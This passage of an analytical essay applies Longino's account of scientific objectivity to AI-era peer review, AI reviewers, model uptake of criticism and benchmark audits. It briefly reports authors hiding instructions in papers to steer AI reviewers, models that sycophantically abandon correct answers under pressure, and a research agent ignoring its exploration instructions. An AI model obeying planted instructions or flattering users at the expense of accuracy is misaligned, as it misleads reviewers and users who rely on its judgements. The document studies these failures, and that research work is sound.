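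Having several journals makes the problem worse, because authors can send a rejected paper to the next one, and they learn little from a rejection if reviews are mostly noise. Editors can reject more papers without review, and in the model with one journal this helps everyone. But when journals share reviewers, editors send too many papers out for review, because each journal gets the full benefit of a review and only part of the harm from tiring the reviewer.

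The spiral can end without collapse, with submissions settling at a higher level or slowly returning to the old one after a temporary surge. Bergstrom and Gross also treat the quality of papers as fixed, but authors may take less care when they expect careless reviewers.

They mention AI only in passing, but it plainly affects *c*. If AI halved the cost of submitting in the example, authors would submit with any chance above 5 per cent. Liu and Tan build this into their version of the model. They keep the reviewers' error at a base level σ₀² until submissions *S* exceed the reviewers' capacity *K*, after which it grows with the overload:

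σ²(*S*) = σ₀² × [1 + α(*S*/*K* − 1)]

Here α measures how much overwork reduces accuracy. In Liu and Tan's main scenario, AI cuts the cost of submitting from 0.20 to 0.08, while capacity and base error hardly change. Nearly all authors then submit, up from 53 per cent, and the average quality of accepted papers falls from 0.447 to 0.346. The change comes suddenly once the cost falls below a critical point. Doubling capacity does not reverse it, but roughly halving the base error does. They conclude that peer review needs AI assistance, since they see no other way to improve accuracy on that scale.

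Their conclusion is stronger than their model supports. The average quality of all papers in the model, accepted or not, is about 0.286, so even the "collapsed" journal still selects better papers than a lottery would. The model also uses *K* for both the reviewers' capacity and the number of papers accepted, so it cannot show what would happen if reviewers worked faster and the journal accepted no more papers. And the accuracy tools that Liu and Tan list include better matching of reviewers to papers and structured forms for evaluation, neither of which requires AI to write a review. (They also develop an AI reviewing tool.)

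Bergstrom and Gross suggest other possible remedies, such as paying reviewers and passing on the reviews of rejected papers to the next journal. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) proposes that researchers first rank short summaries, at a rate of ten an hour, with twenty people ranking each paper. In its model, a single full review has a correlation of only about 0.54 with a paper's quality, so many quick judgements can compete with a few slow ones. Even if every reviewer became twice as noisy as today, the scheme would accept 90 per cent of the papers that rank between the top 3 and the top 10 per cent.

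All these models treat review as a way of sorting papers. ICLR's organisers likewise rank separating signal from noise as the most important function of review, above improving the work. Longino's condition concerns the criticism itself, so a venue that sorted papers perfectly but published no objections would not meet it. A venue that published probing reviews that others could answer might meet it, even if it sorted papers badly.

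### AI-written reviews at ICLR

ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers, so outsiders can study what happens when reviewers use AI. ICLR's 2026 rules let reviewers use language models if they disclosed it, kept the papers confidential and took responsibility for what they submitted. Some authors have hidden instructions in the text of their papers to influence AI reviewers.

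In November 2025, authors began to complain of careless reviews that seemed to come from language models. Pangram, a company that sells a detector of AI-written text, then analysed all the submissions to ICLR 2026 and about 70,000 reviews written that autumn. It classified about 21 per cent of the reviews as fully AI-generated. Liu and Tan cite an estimate that at least 15.8 per cent of reviews for ICLR 2024 were AI-assisted. The two figures do not show a trend, because the earlier one also counts reviews that people wrote with some AI help.

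The detector seems accurate enough to support the overall finding. NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, says that internal and external audits found a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent. At that rate, 70,000 human-written reviews would produce fewer than 70 false positives, far below the 14,700 that make up the reported 21 per cent. The rate might be higher for texts as short as reviews, but it would have to be about 200 times higher for false positives to explain the result. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) also found the detector's performance on data from 2022 impressive, but did not consider it grounds for judging individual reviews.

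An AI-text detector can at best tell whether a model produced the words. One reviewer may have read the paper closely, made her own notes and had a model turn them into paragraphs. Another may have uploaded the paper to a model and pasted its answer. Both reviews could get the same score from the detector, though only the second reviewer has failed to review the paper.

ICLR's organisers therefore used detectors only to decide which reviews to look at. They ran two detectors on every review and told the area chairs, the researchers who oversee the reviewers, which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-written. The area chairs then judged the quality of those reviews. Reviewers repeatedly flagged for poor work will lose their place in the pool, and the organisers warned that false claims or invented references in a review could lead to the rejection of the reviewer's own submissions. They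 also asked authors to report bad reviews privately. Plagiarism Today doubts that this works for favourable reviews, since an author has little reason to report one, and AI reviews tend to be more positive.

The organisers thanked researchers outside the committee for finding some of the problems, and credited the policy of publishing reviews. A journal with confidential reviews could have had just as many AI-written ones without its readers finding out. The venue worked as Longino hoped, although the criticism was of the reviewing itself.

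The discussion of the papers went less well, for a reason unrelated to AI. Someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing website to release the names of authors and reviewers, and reviewers began to receive threats. The organisers froze the discussion, restored the scores from before the authors' replies, and asked new area chairs to infer how each discussion would have ended. Acceptances then followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years. The organisers took this as a sign that their measures had worked, but it might also mean that the discussion seldom changes the outcome.

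### Official trials of AI reviewing

ICML, also a machine-learning conference, tested two rules in 2026. One banned reviewers from using language models. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to list the paper's strengths and weaknesses or write the whole review. The conference assigned some reviewers to a rule at random, and Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, reports that the rule had almost no effect on decisions, scores or reviewers' confidence. Reviews under the permissive rule were 5.5 to 7 per cent longer.

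This is weak evidence about AI reviewing, because many reviewers broke their rule. In an anonymous survey with 1,486 responses, 22.5 per cent of those under the ban said they had used a model, and 36.5 per cent of those under the permissive rule said they had used one in a way it prohibited. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* reports that the organisers caught 506 offenders and rejected 497 papers linked to them. If half of the conference's 17,000 reviewers worked under the ban and the survey is representative, about 1,900 broke it, nearly four times as many as the organisers caught.

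argmin's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* describes how the organisers watermarked papers to trap reviewers who uploaded them to a model, then checked about 800 flagged reviews by hand. The post calls this absurd, because reviewing on such a scale had already lost its meaning and mainly decides which papers researchers can list on their CVs. That is too sweeping, since some reviews do lead authors to correct mistakes. But Longino would recognise the complaint: researchers value the paper and treat criticism of it as a chore.

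Other organisers have commissioned AI reviews themselves. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) notes that the AI conference AAAI used AI reviewers on all 22,977 submissions to its main track for 2026. The paper also reports an experiment in which 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, one criticism at a time. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human reviewer, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported.

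Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21.0 per cent of their criticisms, compared with 3.1 per cent for pairs of humans. This is evidence that a panel of AI reviewers supplies fewer perspectives than its size suggests, and it is more direct evidence than similarity of ideas. Some overlap is desirable, though, because good reviewers should all notice a fatal flaw. Low overlap may also mean only that careless reviewers complained about different minor points.

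Google's Paper Assistant Tool criticises papers before reviewers see them. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) offered it free to ICLR authors for a week in September. It reports that at ICML, 35.4 per cent of responding authors with theoretical results said the tool had found significant gaps that took over an hour to fix, and 31 per cent of those with experimental results said it had prompted new experiments. These results are promising, but they come from authors who chose to respond, and Google staff helped write the post. Only a paper's authors see the feedback, so if they wrongly dismiss an objection, no reviewer or reader will know it was raised. Agents4Science, by contrast, published its AI reviews. Google's tool may improve many papers without adding to the public criticism Longino asks for.

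### Limits on submissions

Venues have also tried to reduce the number of papers. The preprint server arXiv now accepts computer-science review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them. In *Are AI Tools Killing Review Articles?*, Aaron Tay quotes arXiv's reasons, which were an "unmanageable influx" and papers that were often "little more than annotated bibliographies." At NeurIPS 2026, 273 of the 969 submissions to the position-paper track got the highest possible score from Pangram's detector, which means that AI had contributed substantially throughout the text.

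The limit also hinders criticism. Researchers use review articles and position papers to assess a whole field and argue that its assumptions are wrong. A scientist who wants to object that everyone in her field treats hormones as causes might well write one. Under arXiv's rule, she must first persuade referees, possibly from the same field, while a paper that reports a new experiment based on that assumption can appear at once.

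For its 2027 conference, ICLR limited every author to 20 submissions, and authors new to the field's main conferences to one. In 2026 about a fifth of submissions had no author qualified to review, so they added to the load without adding reviewers. The organisers rejected a quarter of these submissions without full review and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate, though they called many of them excellent. If the figure of 60,000 is right, the limits have left submissions far above what the reviewers of 2026 could handle. The cap of 20 could have little effect, since fewer than 0.2 per cent of authors had exceeded it.

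Hiemstra proposes that conferences invite all their speakers, partly to improve the representation of women and researchers from low-income countries. That would end the overload, but it would also close the venue to any critic the organisers had not thought of.

### Results on a company's own page

A company can announce results on its own website without waiting for reviewers. If no reply can appear there, the website is not a venue for criticism. That alone does not violate Longino's condition, which applies to communities, because a community can discuss the results elsewhere. Critics of OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts and its later announcements have done so in newspapers, blogs and their own papers.

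But scattered criticism is easy to miss. Reviews of an ICLR paper appear beside it on the conference's site, whereas readers of a company's announcement have to search for objections and may not know that any exist. The company could fix this with little effort by linking each manuscript to a public discussion on a site it does not control, so that it could not remove embarrassing comments.

It would be harder to find enough referees. As a rough estimate, refereeing only the 372 principal results in OpenAI's release would take 372 × 2 × 40 = 29,760 hours, assuming two referees per result and 40 hours per referee for a long proof. If a mathematician can spare 100 hours a year for refereeing, that would occupy about 300 mathematicians for a year.

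Lean proofs reduce the work of refereeing. If each referee needs only 8 hours to compare the formal statement with the ordinary one and judge its importance, for the 42 per cent of results with a Lean proof, the total falls to about 19,800 hours, or work for 200 mathematicians. If every report on every result took 10 hours, the total would be 7,440 hours. None of these totals includes the companion manuscripts, and the work cannot be divided freely among mathematicians, because only a few specialists can referee some of the proofs.

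### When an AI review adds criticism

An externalist would hand reviewing over to AI as soon as its scores predicted the quality of papers better than human reviewers' scores do, and would not mind if the reviews went unpublished. Under ICML's permissive rule, the model helps with reading and a person makes the assessment, which is closer to the view that AI systems are tools. Koskinen's argument raises a problem for ICLR's rule that reviewers are responsible for AI-written reviews. A reviewer can accept the penalty for a false claim, but she cannot explain why an objection holds if she has not worked through the paper.

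People who think AI systems can take part in criticism have the strongest reason to want AI reviews labelled and published alongside human ones, with room for authors to reply. OpenAIReview also argues that AI reviewing should be open. Open, labelled reviews fit Longino's condition on venues better than what happened at ICLR, where models wrote reviews under human reviewers' names. When AI reviews are labelled, outsiders can look for weaknesses that the AI reviewers share.

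A conference could test whether AI reviews add real criticism by taking 2,000 submissions with three human reviews each, then adding an AI review to a random half and a fourth human review to the rest. Experts who did not know the source of a criticism would judge whether it was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the first three reviewers had already made it. Neither authors' satisfaction nor agreement with human scores would show that the AI reviews added real criticism.

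The last of these judgements could reverse the result. Suppose the average AI review contains ten criticisms, of which seven are correct and three are important, but the first three reviewers had already made two of those three. The average extra human review contains five, of which four are correct and two are important, and both of those are new. The AI review has more correct criticisms, but the human review has twice as many important new ones. The experts should also count criticisms of background assumptions separately, because a reviewer could do well on the other measures by catching errors in calculation without ever questioning an assumption.

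## Uptake of criticism by AI systems and their owners

A community that published every objection it received but never changed its beliefs in response would satisfy Longino's condition on venues but not her condition on uptake. King, Morgan-Olsen and Wong, in *Identifying Difference, Engaging Dissent*, hold that uptake requires every side to accept that discussion may lead it to revise its beliefs and practices. Uptake is a condition on communities, but if AI systems do much of the research, many of a community's claims will come from them. It then matters whether criticism changes a system's answers within a conversation, whether the change lasts into later conversations, and whether its owner acts on the criticism.

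### Revising for reasons or under pressure

Suppose an AI author receives 100 valid objections to its papers and 100 invalid ones, and revises after 80 of the valid objections and 70 of the invalid ones. It is mostly deferring to whoever objects, though it would look responsive to someone who checked only the valid objections. An editor could infer little from a revision about whether the objection was valid, because 53 per cent of the revisions (80 of 150) follow valid objections, and 50 per cent of all the objections are valid. An author that revised after 60 valid objections and 10 invalid ones would miss more good criticism, but 86 per cent of its revisions would be warranted.

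Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, measured this difference, which they call selectivity, for ten language models on multiple-choice questions. If a model's first answer was right, a simulated user suggested a wrong one. If it was wrong, the user suggested the right one. Five of the models show how much the results varied:

| Model | Gave up a right answer | Accepted a right correction | Selectivity (points) |
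|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 79.9% | 71.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.6% | 99.8% | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.9% | 31.6% | 27.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Gemma3-4B | 49.9% | 35.8% | −14.1 |

SmolLM3-3B accepted every correction, so a test that used only good advice would suggest perfect uptake. GPT-4o mini seldom changed its answers, whether they were right or wrong. These models are all old or small, so the figures are weak evidence about the best current systems.

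The simulated users also gave no reasons, so a model could do well by recognising the right answer without weighing any argument. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) propose judging a revision by the support available when the model made it. This is a better standard because good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer, and a baseless assertion is sometimes true. It is also closer to Longino's standard, under which uptake should depend on the content of criticism.

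*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested how four small open models responded to evidence and to social pressure. The models either read a reference note that supported the right answer or faced a user who named a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?" Llama-3.1-8B gave up 70.5 per cent of its right answers under pressure and corrected 60.7 per cent of its wrong ones after reading the note. Qwen3-8B gave up only 17.1 per cent and corrected 53.7 per cent. But when the user presented the same note as a personal opinion, Qwen3-8B corrected only 40 per cent of its wrong answers, and the other three models also corrected fewer. Since the evidence was the same, the models were responding partly to how it was presented.

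Tone can matter even more. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) challenged eight models with answers from other models. The models were persuaded 84.5 per cent of the time when a user only stated what the answer should be, 56.1 per cent when a formal request asked them to assess the other model's full reasoning, and 24.1 per cent when a formal request gave only the other model's answer. The blunt statement and the answer-only request contained the same information about the question, but the formal wording also told the model to consider its own earlier analysis.

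A challenge that offers no argument or evidence can make an AI system's answers worse. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models changed 4 to 11 per cent of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that such challenges turn right answers into wrong ones but do not correct answers that were already wrong.

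Models can be stubborn too. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave them advice supposedly from another model. In their main experiment, the model changed its answer 13.1 per cent of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5 per cent of the time when it could not. Yet the models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. Suppose a model is 75 per cent confident in one answer, and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time picks the other. By Bayes' theorem, the model's confidence should fall to

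(0.75 × 0.3) / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7) = 0.56.

The AI system should keep its answer but be less sure of it. An AI author might defend a claim merely because it was already in the draft, then drop it as soon as a referee objected without giving a reason.

In tests of newer models by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 78 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 did so 21 per cent. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Sonnet 5's rate rose to 98 per cent, but Opus 5's rose only to 27 per cent. Half of the suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 also missed good corrections. Telling the models that only a private grader would see their answers made little difference, which counts against the idea that they were flattering the user. Shapira and colleagues conclude that models give too much weight to unsupported claims in general,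 including those from users.

Owners could damage uptake by training models to keep their answers under pressure. Ma and colleagues found this when they trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep its right answers. On one set of fact-checking questions, the rate at which it gave up right answers fell by 32.9 percentage points, but the rate at which it corrected wrong answers after seeing evidence also fell, by about 50 points. Training it both to keep right answers and to correct wrong ones worked better, though it did not remove the conflict on every set of questions.

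Users can address this without retraining the model. In Kim and Khashabi's experiments, models corrected themselves most reliably when they compared their own answer and a competing one side by side, instead of receiving the competing answer as a challenge. A journal could therefore give an objection and the original argument to a fresh copy of an AI author, without saying which one the author wrote.

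### Two research projects

Multiple-choice questions are a poor substitute for research, where answering an objection may take days of new experiments. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to real scientific criticism. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS but not yet public. One was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use, separate computing for experiments, and web access. It could not look up the findings, because they were not online. The original researchers then graded the agent's papers as conference referees would.

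The referees gave the first paper 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The first paper's referee called its experimental choices "bizarre" and thought the results came from choices made after the fact. In the second paper, the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal would work. Its referee called this "proof by example". Both referees found the writing hard to follow.

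Each agent could send drafts to a separate copy of the model that acted as a referee, and to outside AI reviewing tools. The model's own reviews never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and they raised many of the objections that the human referees raised later. For example, both the final AI review and the human referee's report on the first paper included the objection that the agent had hand-picked the traits it studied.

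The agents responded to criticism mainly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. This is a form of uptake, but it does not fix a badly chosen data set. The agents could have gathered better data or started again, since both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewing tool and treated serious objections much like minor ones.

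The agents responded better to their own data than to criticism. One ran a test that overturned its paper's main claim, and reported the result. The other found an error in a replication that had seemed to reverse its paper's conclusion. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a stronger case. The agents could accept that a claim was false, but they could not use criticism to design a better study.

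Two papers are too few to show how common this failure is. The referees knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not report failure instead. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, most of the same problems appeared, though this agent did find a real-world data set. The study also cannot establish that the AI reviewers were good judges, since reviewers that rejected everything would also have rejected these two papers.

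### Why corrections do not last

A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. A user's correction only becomes part of the text that the model reads in that conversation, which is why a fresh copy of the AI reviewer could repeat an objection that one laboratory had already answered. For a correction to last, the owner has to retrain the model, or somebody has to store the correction in a file that the model reads in later conversations.

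A stored correction may not help if the model uses it poorly. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment by researchers at Epoch, an organisation that studies AI progress, in which several leading models played a complex board game and wrote down the lessons they had learned, but had not improved after 30 games. The result is discouraging, even though a board game is not science, because the game gives quick and clear feedback. The research agents also kept a log. Early in the project they acknowledged their instructions about exploration, but they then did not follow them. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the instructions lost their influence as the software compressed older material to make room for new.

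Retraining could fail for a different reason. Suppose a journal publishes a paper claiming that a hormone causes aggression, 30 later papers cite it, and the journal then retracts it. A model's training data may contain the claim 31 times and the retraction notice once, or not at all if the retraction came after training. The model could then keep repeating the claim to people who do not know the paper was retracted. This is probably less likely in famous cases. Debunking Andrew Wakefield's 1998 claim of a link between a vaccine and autism took 12 years, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But so many people have since written about the case that a model's training data probably covers the debunking too.

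Researchers could test how much retractions affect a model's answers by asking it about claims from obscure papers, some retracted before its training and some after. If the model endorsed both groups of claims equally often, and the papers were otherwise alike, the earlier retractions would have had no detectable effect.

Looking up each paper in a database of retractions would be more dependable than waiting for the next round of training. Models would probably accept the database's answer, because Shapira and colleagues found them especially likely to adopt an answer that came from a lookup tool. However, most models were nearly as likely to adopt an answer when a user merely said that the tool had returned it. Someone might therefore get a model to disregard a sound paper just by claiming that the database listed it as retracted.

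### What outside critics can change

Scientists who use a closed model can add such a database, but they cannot retrain the model. Lee notes that the designers of the AI reviewer built on GPT-4o can rewrite its prompts to make its scores more accurate, but cannot modify the underlying model. Shapira and colleagues could only instruct closed models not to defer to users. In open models, they could also find a tiny set of weights that supported this deference and set them to zero. This made the models defer much less, but also weakened their response to reliable corrections.

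Kirgis and colleagues found that instructions can have little effect on agents. In trial runs, their agents had settled on an approach too early, so the team told later agents to spend a minimum amount of time exploring. One of these planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to a method after five. The team also asked another model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the software that ran the agents, with limited success. However, the researchers could repair faults in that software themselves because its code was open.

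The owner of a closed system therefore often decides whether criticism changes it. After public complaints about excessive flattery in 2025, OpenAI returned ChatGPT to an earlier version. This was a real and quick response to criticism, but the tendency was not confined to the withdrawn version. In Kim and Khashabi's tests, another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, gave up 46.6 per cent of its right answers when a user flatly asserted a different one. The reversal also does not show whether OpenAI was persuaded by the criticism or worried about losing customers.

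OpenAI's withdrawal of the three mathematics manuscripts is a clearer case of uptake, because the company acted on the sign error itself. But a sign error is easy to concede, whereas accepting the objection to its Yang–Mills announcement would require the company to withdraw its claim about the Millennium Prize problem. DeepMind's release of the AlphaFold 3 code is an intermediate case, because the company could have been responding to either the scientists' reasons or their public pressure.

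### Human scientists also resist criticism

It would be unfair to hold AI systems to a standard that people do not meet. Advocates of cold fusion were convinced they had produced it, even though attempts to replicate their experiments failed. King and colleagues review research on political debate and conclude that discussion changes minds less readily than philosophers hope. One reason they give is misidentified dissent, in which people start from opposing positions without working out what kind of disagreement they have. A critic of the hormone laboratory might doubt that hormones are causes, or accept that they are but object to how the laboratory measures aggression. If the laboratory hears only that the critic rejects its conclusion, it may answer the wrong objection.

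The philosopher Miriam Solomon argues that stubborn individuals can make a community more rational. A theory may explain some data that its rivals cannot, and people who refuse to give it up keep attention on those data. But Solomon's argument requires different people to have different biases. If 1,000 laboratories use the same model, its resistance to criticism protects the same theory in all of them, and its tendency to yield may lead them all to abandon the same theory under similar pressure.

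Shared weights also have an advantage, because an owner could correct every copy of a model in one update. Human researchers change their minds one by one, so a correction can take decades to spread through a field. AI-led science could therefore respond to criticism faster than human science if owners had good reasons for their corrections and outsiders could check those reasons.

### A record of revisions

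Showing that AI systems and their owners respond to the content of criticism would take more than a list of the changes they made. Critics with good evidence also tend to be insistent, so a list would not show which of the two had led to a revision. Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, separate them by testing a model on the same claim with and without relevant new evidence, and with and without pressure from someone who wants a particular conclusion. An invented model might revise its claims at these rates:

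| | Critic does not insist | Critic insists |
|---|---|---|
| No new evidence | 5% | 45% |
| New evidence | 50% | 90% |

In the full table, evidence raises the rate by 45 points and insistence by 40, so the model responds to pressure almost as much as to reasons. Comparing only the 5 per cent with the 90 per cent would miss the effect of insistence and suggest excellent uptake. Guo and Cui warn that such measurements can change with the wording of the test and the form of the answer. They also found that telling a model to resist pressure sometimes made it move in the opposite direction, which is no better a response to criticism. The test would therefore need several wordings and enough cases to detect both problems.

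A useful record of uptake would include each objection, the evidence offered for it, the version of the model, and the model's answers before and after the objection. People who did not know whether the model had changed its answer would judge whether the objection was sound. Someone would then ask the model the same question in a new conversation a month later, and again after the owner's next release, to see whether the correction had lasted.

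Owners would need to keep a similar record, including the criticisms they rejected and why. Outsiders could then check whether a company was responding only to publicity, by comparing how often it acted on sound objections that had made the news with how often it acted on equally sound ones that few people had noticed.

Old versions of models would also have to remain available. Nee and colleagues had to leave 45 questions out of part of their analysis because the questions had been repaired after the original tests and one of the models was no longer available to answer the new versions.

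## Public standards when owners and machines set the criteria

Anyone keeping a record of uptake needs a standard for judging which objections were sound. In Longino's account, standards determine which criticism a community must answer, and are themselves open to criticism. She holds that their authority depends on whether they still help the community learn what it wants to know. She argues that "find the truth" is too vague an aim to direct research, because communities look for particular kinds of truth. Some biologists study how an organism develops and others study the history of a lineage, so a standard that suits one group may not suit the other.

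The double role causes trouble even among human scientists. AI adds to the trouble because the company that owns a system may also write a test for it, run the test and publish the score.

### Two objections to Longino's standards

The philosopher Anna Leuschner argued in 2012 that the condition is circular. Eigi (2019) sets out the charge in *How to think about shared norms and pluralism without circularity*: an objective community has to include all relevant perspectives, and it needs objective standards to tell which perspectives are relevant, but on Longino's account only an objective community can produce such standards. Critics of one standard can appeal to others that everybody currently accepts, but that does not help people whom the community has never admitted. For example, if toxicologists listen only to people who accept their standards, they will not hear from anyone who thinks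 the standards are wrong.

Leuschner would use political decisions to break the circle. Governments can set up expert bodies and decide who sits on them, and her example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Eigi replies that an invitation may not be enough, because experts can invite outsiders and then ignore them. Drawing on the philosopher Isabelle Peschard, she proposes that people can share norms without agreeing on a fixed list of methods, if they are accountable to one another and treat each other's claims as something they have to answer. Eigi's example is a 2005 assessment of the Arctic climate. Indigenous peoples contributed knowledge of snow, ice and seasonal weather, and they reviewed and wrote parts of the report without scientific training.

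Eigi's reply answers the charge of circularity, because a community can start with imperfect standards and improve them as new members object. It is less helpful when one side does not want to be accountable. The Arctic scientists had a reason to listen because they needed the knowledge, but a company whose product has done well on a test has much less reason to listen to critics of the test.

Lari (2024) raises a separate objection in *What counts as relevant criticism?* Longino says that a community's goals are open to criticism, but also that it need only answer criticism that bears on its goals. Suppose a critic tells the hormone laboratory to stop looking for the causes of aggression and find out how to house animals so that they fight less. The first principle requires the laboratory to answer her, but the second allows it to ignore her because her suggestion would not help it find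 causes.

Lari's real-world example is economics. Some feminist economists want the field to study "social provisioning", meaning all the ways societies secure what people need, including unpaid care. They also want economists to use interviews and fieldwork. Most mainstream economists define their field by its methods, such as modelling people as choosing the best option available to them. Lari found hardly any references in mainstream journals to a 1995 paper by Julie Nelson that challenged this definition, even though a leading economics journal had published it.

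Lari resolves the conflict by separating two kinds of discussion. When economists argue about the best way to reach an agreed goal, they can set aside criticism that is irrelevant to that goal. When the goal is in dispute, critics should appeal to what people expect of science in general, such as knowledge that helps to improve society. Economists are then obliged to reply, but not to agree. They might answer that sociologists already do fieldwork better.

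This removes the contradiction, but people can still disagree about whether they are discussing methods or goals. A laboratory could dismiss every awkward objection to its methods as an attack on its goals. Lari also relies on broad agreement about what science is for, and Leuschner could ask who had a say in that agreement.

### What an AI reviewer can detect

Whoever builds an AI reviewer has to decide what it should look for. In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) collected 40 recent papers on AI and the evaluation of science and kept the 23 that explicitly connected a signal a machine can detect with the quality of research. These signals included whether the code reproduces the reported numbers, whether the researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, and whether the result survives changes to the analysis. Hullman, who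 cites Longino on the social basis of standards, thinks the movement to reform science has not established that these signals indicate good research, though the papers often cited it as if it had.

Hullman distinguishes integrity filtering from epistemic filtering. Integrity filtering checks that a paper is what it is presented as, with real citations, unplagiarised text, and code that produces the reported results. Failing this check indicates a serious problem, but a paper can pass and still be bad science. Epistemic filtering uses signals to rank or reject papers by their scientific value. Hullman accepts integrity filtering but objects to epistemic filtering when developers do not explain why a signal should affect the decision.

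An AI reviewer could usefully check whether authors followed their registered plan, which human reviewers rarely do. Hullman cites an analysis of 201 articles in PLOS journals, in which only 14 per cent had a review that mentioned looking at the plan. But rejecting papers that have no plan would penalise exploratory research, and some valid statistical methods let researchers choose an analysis after seeing the data.

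To measure how robust a result is, researchers can use a multiverse analysis, in which they run every reasonable version of an analysis and report how often the result holds. Hullman objects to reading this share as the probability that the claim is true, because the versions are chosen by people rather than randomly sampled, and experts in the same field disagree about which ones belong.

Suppose the hormone laboratory runs 100 versions of its analysis. In 90 it ignores how crowded the cages were, and in all 90 the hormone appears to raise aggression. In the other 10 it adjusts for crowding, and the effect disappears. An AI reviewer would report that the result is 90 per cent robust. A critic then replaces each of the 10 adjusted versions with ten that use different measures of crowding, and still finds no effect. Robustness falls to 47 per cent (90 of 190) without any new data. If the laboratory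 had never recorded crowding, the result would have been 100 per cent robust and could still have been wrong.

The same signal can also be useful for one question and useless for another. Hullman took a statistical model that other researchers had fitted to psychology studies and calculated how much two signals would improve a reviewer's decisions. Statistical significance and the result of an exact replication both helped in judging how large an effect was compared with the noise. Neither helped in judging whether the effect ran in the reported direction. (A signal has no value for a decision if the best choice is the same whatever the signal turns out to be.)

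Authors will also adapt to whatever an AI reviewer rewards. Joachim Baumann and colleagues want a moratorium on AI-generated reviews until tests show, among other things, that authors cannot game them. Hullman thinks a reviewer that authors cannot game is impossible, because no small, stable set of signals captures scientific quality. She would treat each filter as a policy that people can dispute. She does not think it is enough to leave the final decision to a human reviewer, who still sees the signals a developer chose and may not know what they mean.

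Organizers of an overloaded conference could reply that they have to sort papers somehow, and that a weak signal may be better than an exhausted reviewer. They may well be right, but they would have to test that claim. Hullman's survey also does not establish how common the mistake is, because she did not select the papers at random.

### Tests of coding ability

AI evaluation is a good case for examining Longino's public standards condition, because the companies that own AI systems also publish many of the scores and sometimes make the tests.

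OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, in August 2024. A model has to fix a fault in real software and pass tests it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. More than a third of the 138 had tests that required details the problem did not specify, such as, in one case, a function with a particular name.

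By these figures, about 82 problems were flawed, so a model that solved all the sound problems and none of the flawed ones would score 83.6 per cent. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and the test's flaws may explain part of that slowdown.

OpenAI also found that leading models from three companies could reproduce details of the problems or their solutions, so the models had been trained on some of them. It stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

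OpenAI later audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted review judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while human engineers working separately counted 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Some of these flaws must have raised scores. The best pass rate had reached 80.3 per cent, or 587 tasks, but by the lower count only 531 tasks were sound, so a model with that score had passed at least 56 broken ones. One known cause is tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass.

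Anyone could inspect the problems in both sets, and OpenAI changed its mind in public when the evidence went against its own advice. That is close to what Longino wants. However, OpenAI chose the 138 problems for the first audit because its model had trouble with them. An audit of failures finds tests that are unfair to the model, but it can miss tests that are too easy to pass. Owners have an obvious motive to look harder for unfair tests. (OpenAI did not look only for those, since its finding about memorised solutions cast doubt on its own scores.)

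### Secret mathematics problems

Keeping problems secret makes it harder for models to memorise the answers, but it also stops outsiders from checking the problems for errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, which OpenAI supports, is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems. On 11 May 2026, Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them.

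A month later Epoch released a second version, which corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to the list of changes in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Scores rose and rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Epoch's posts collected in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The old scores had therefore understated how many such problems AI systems could solve, but most conclusions about which model was better still held.

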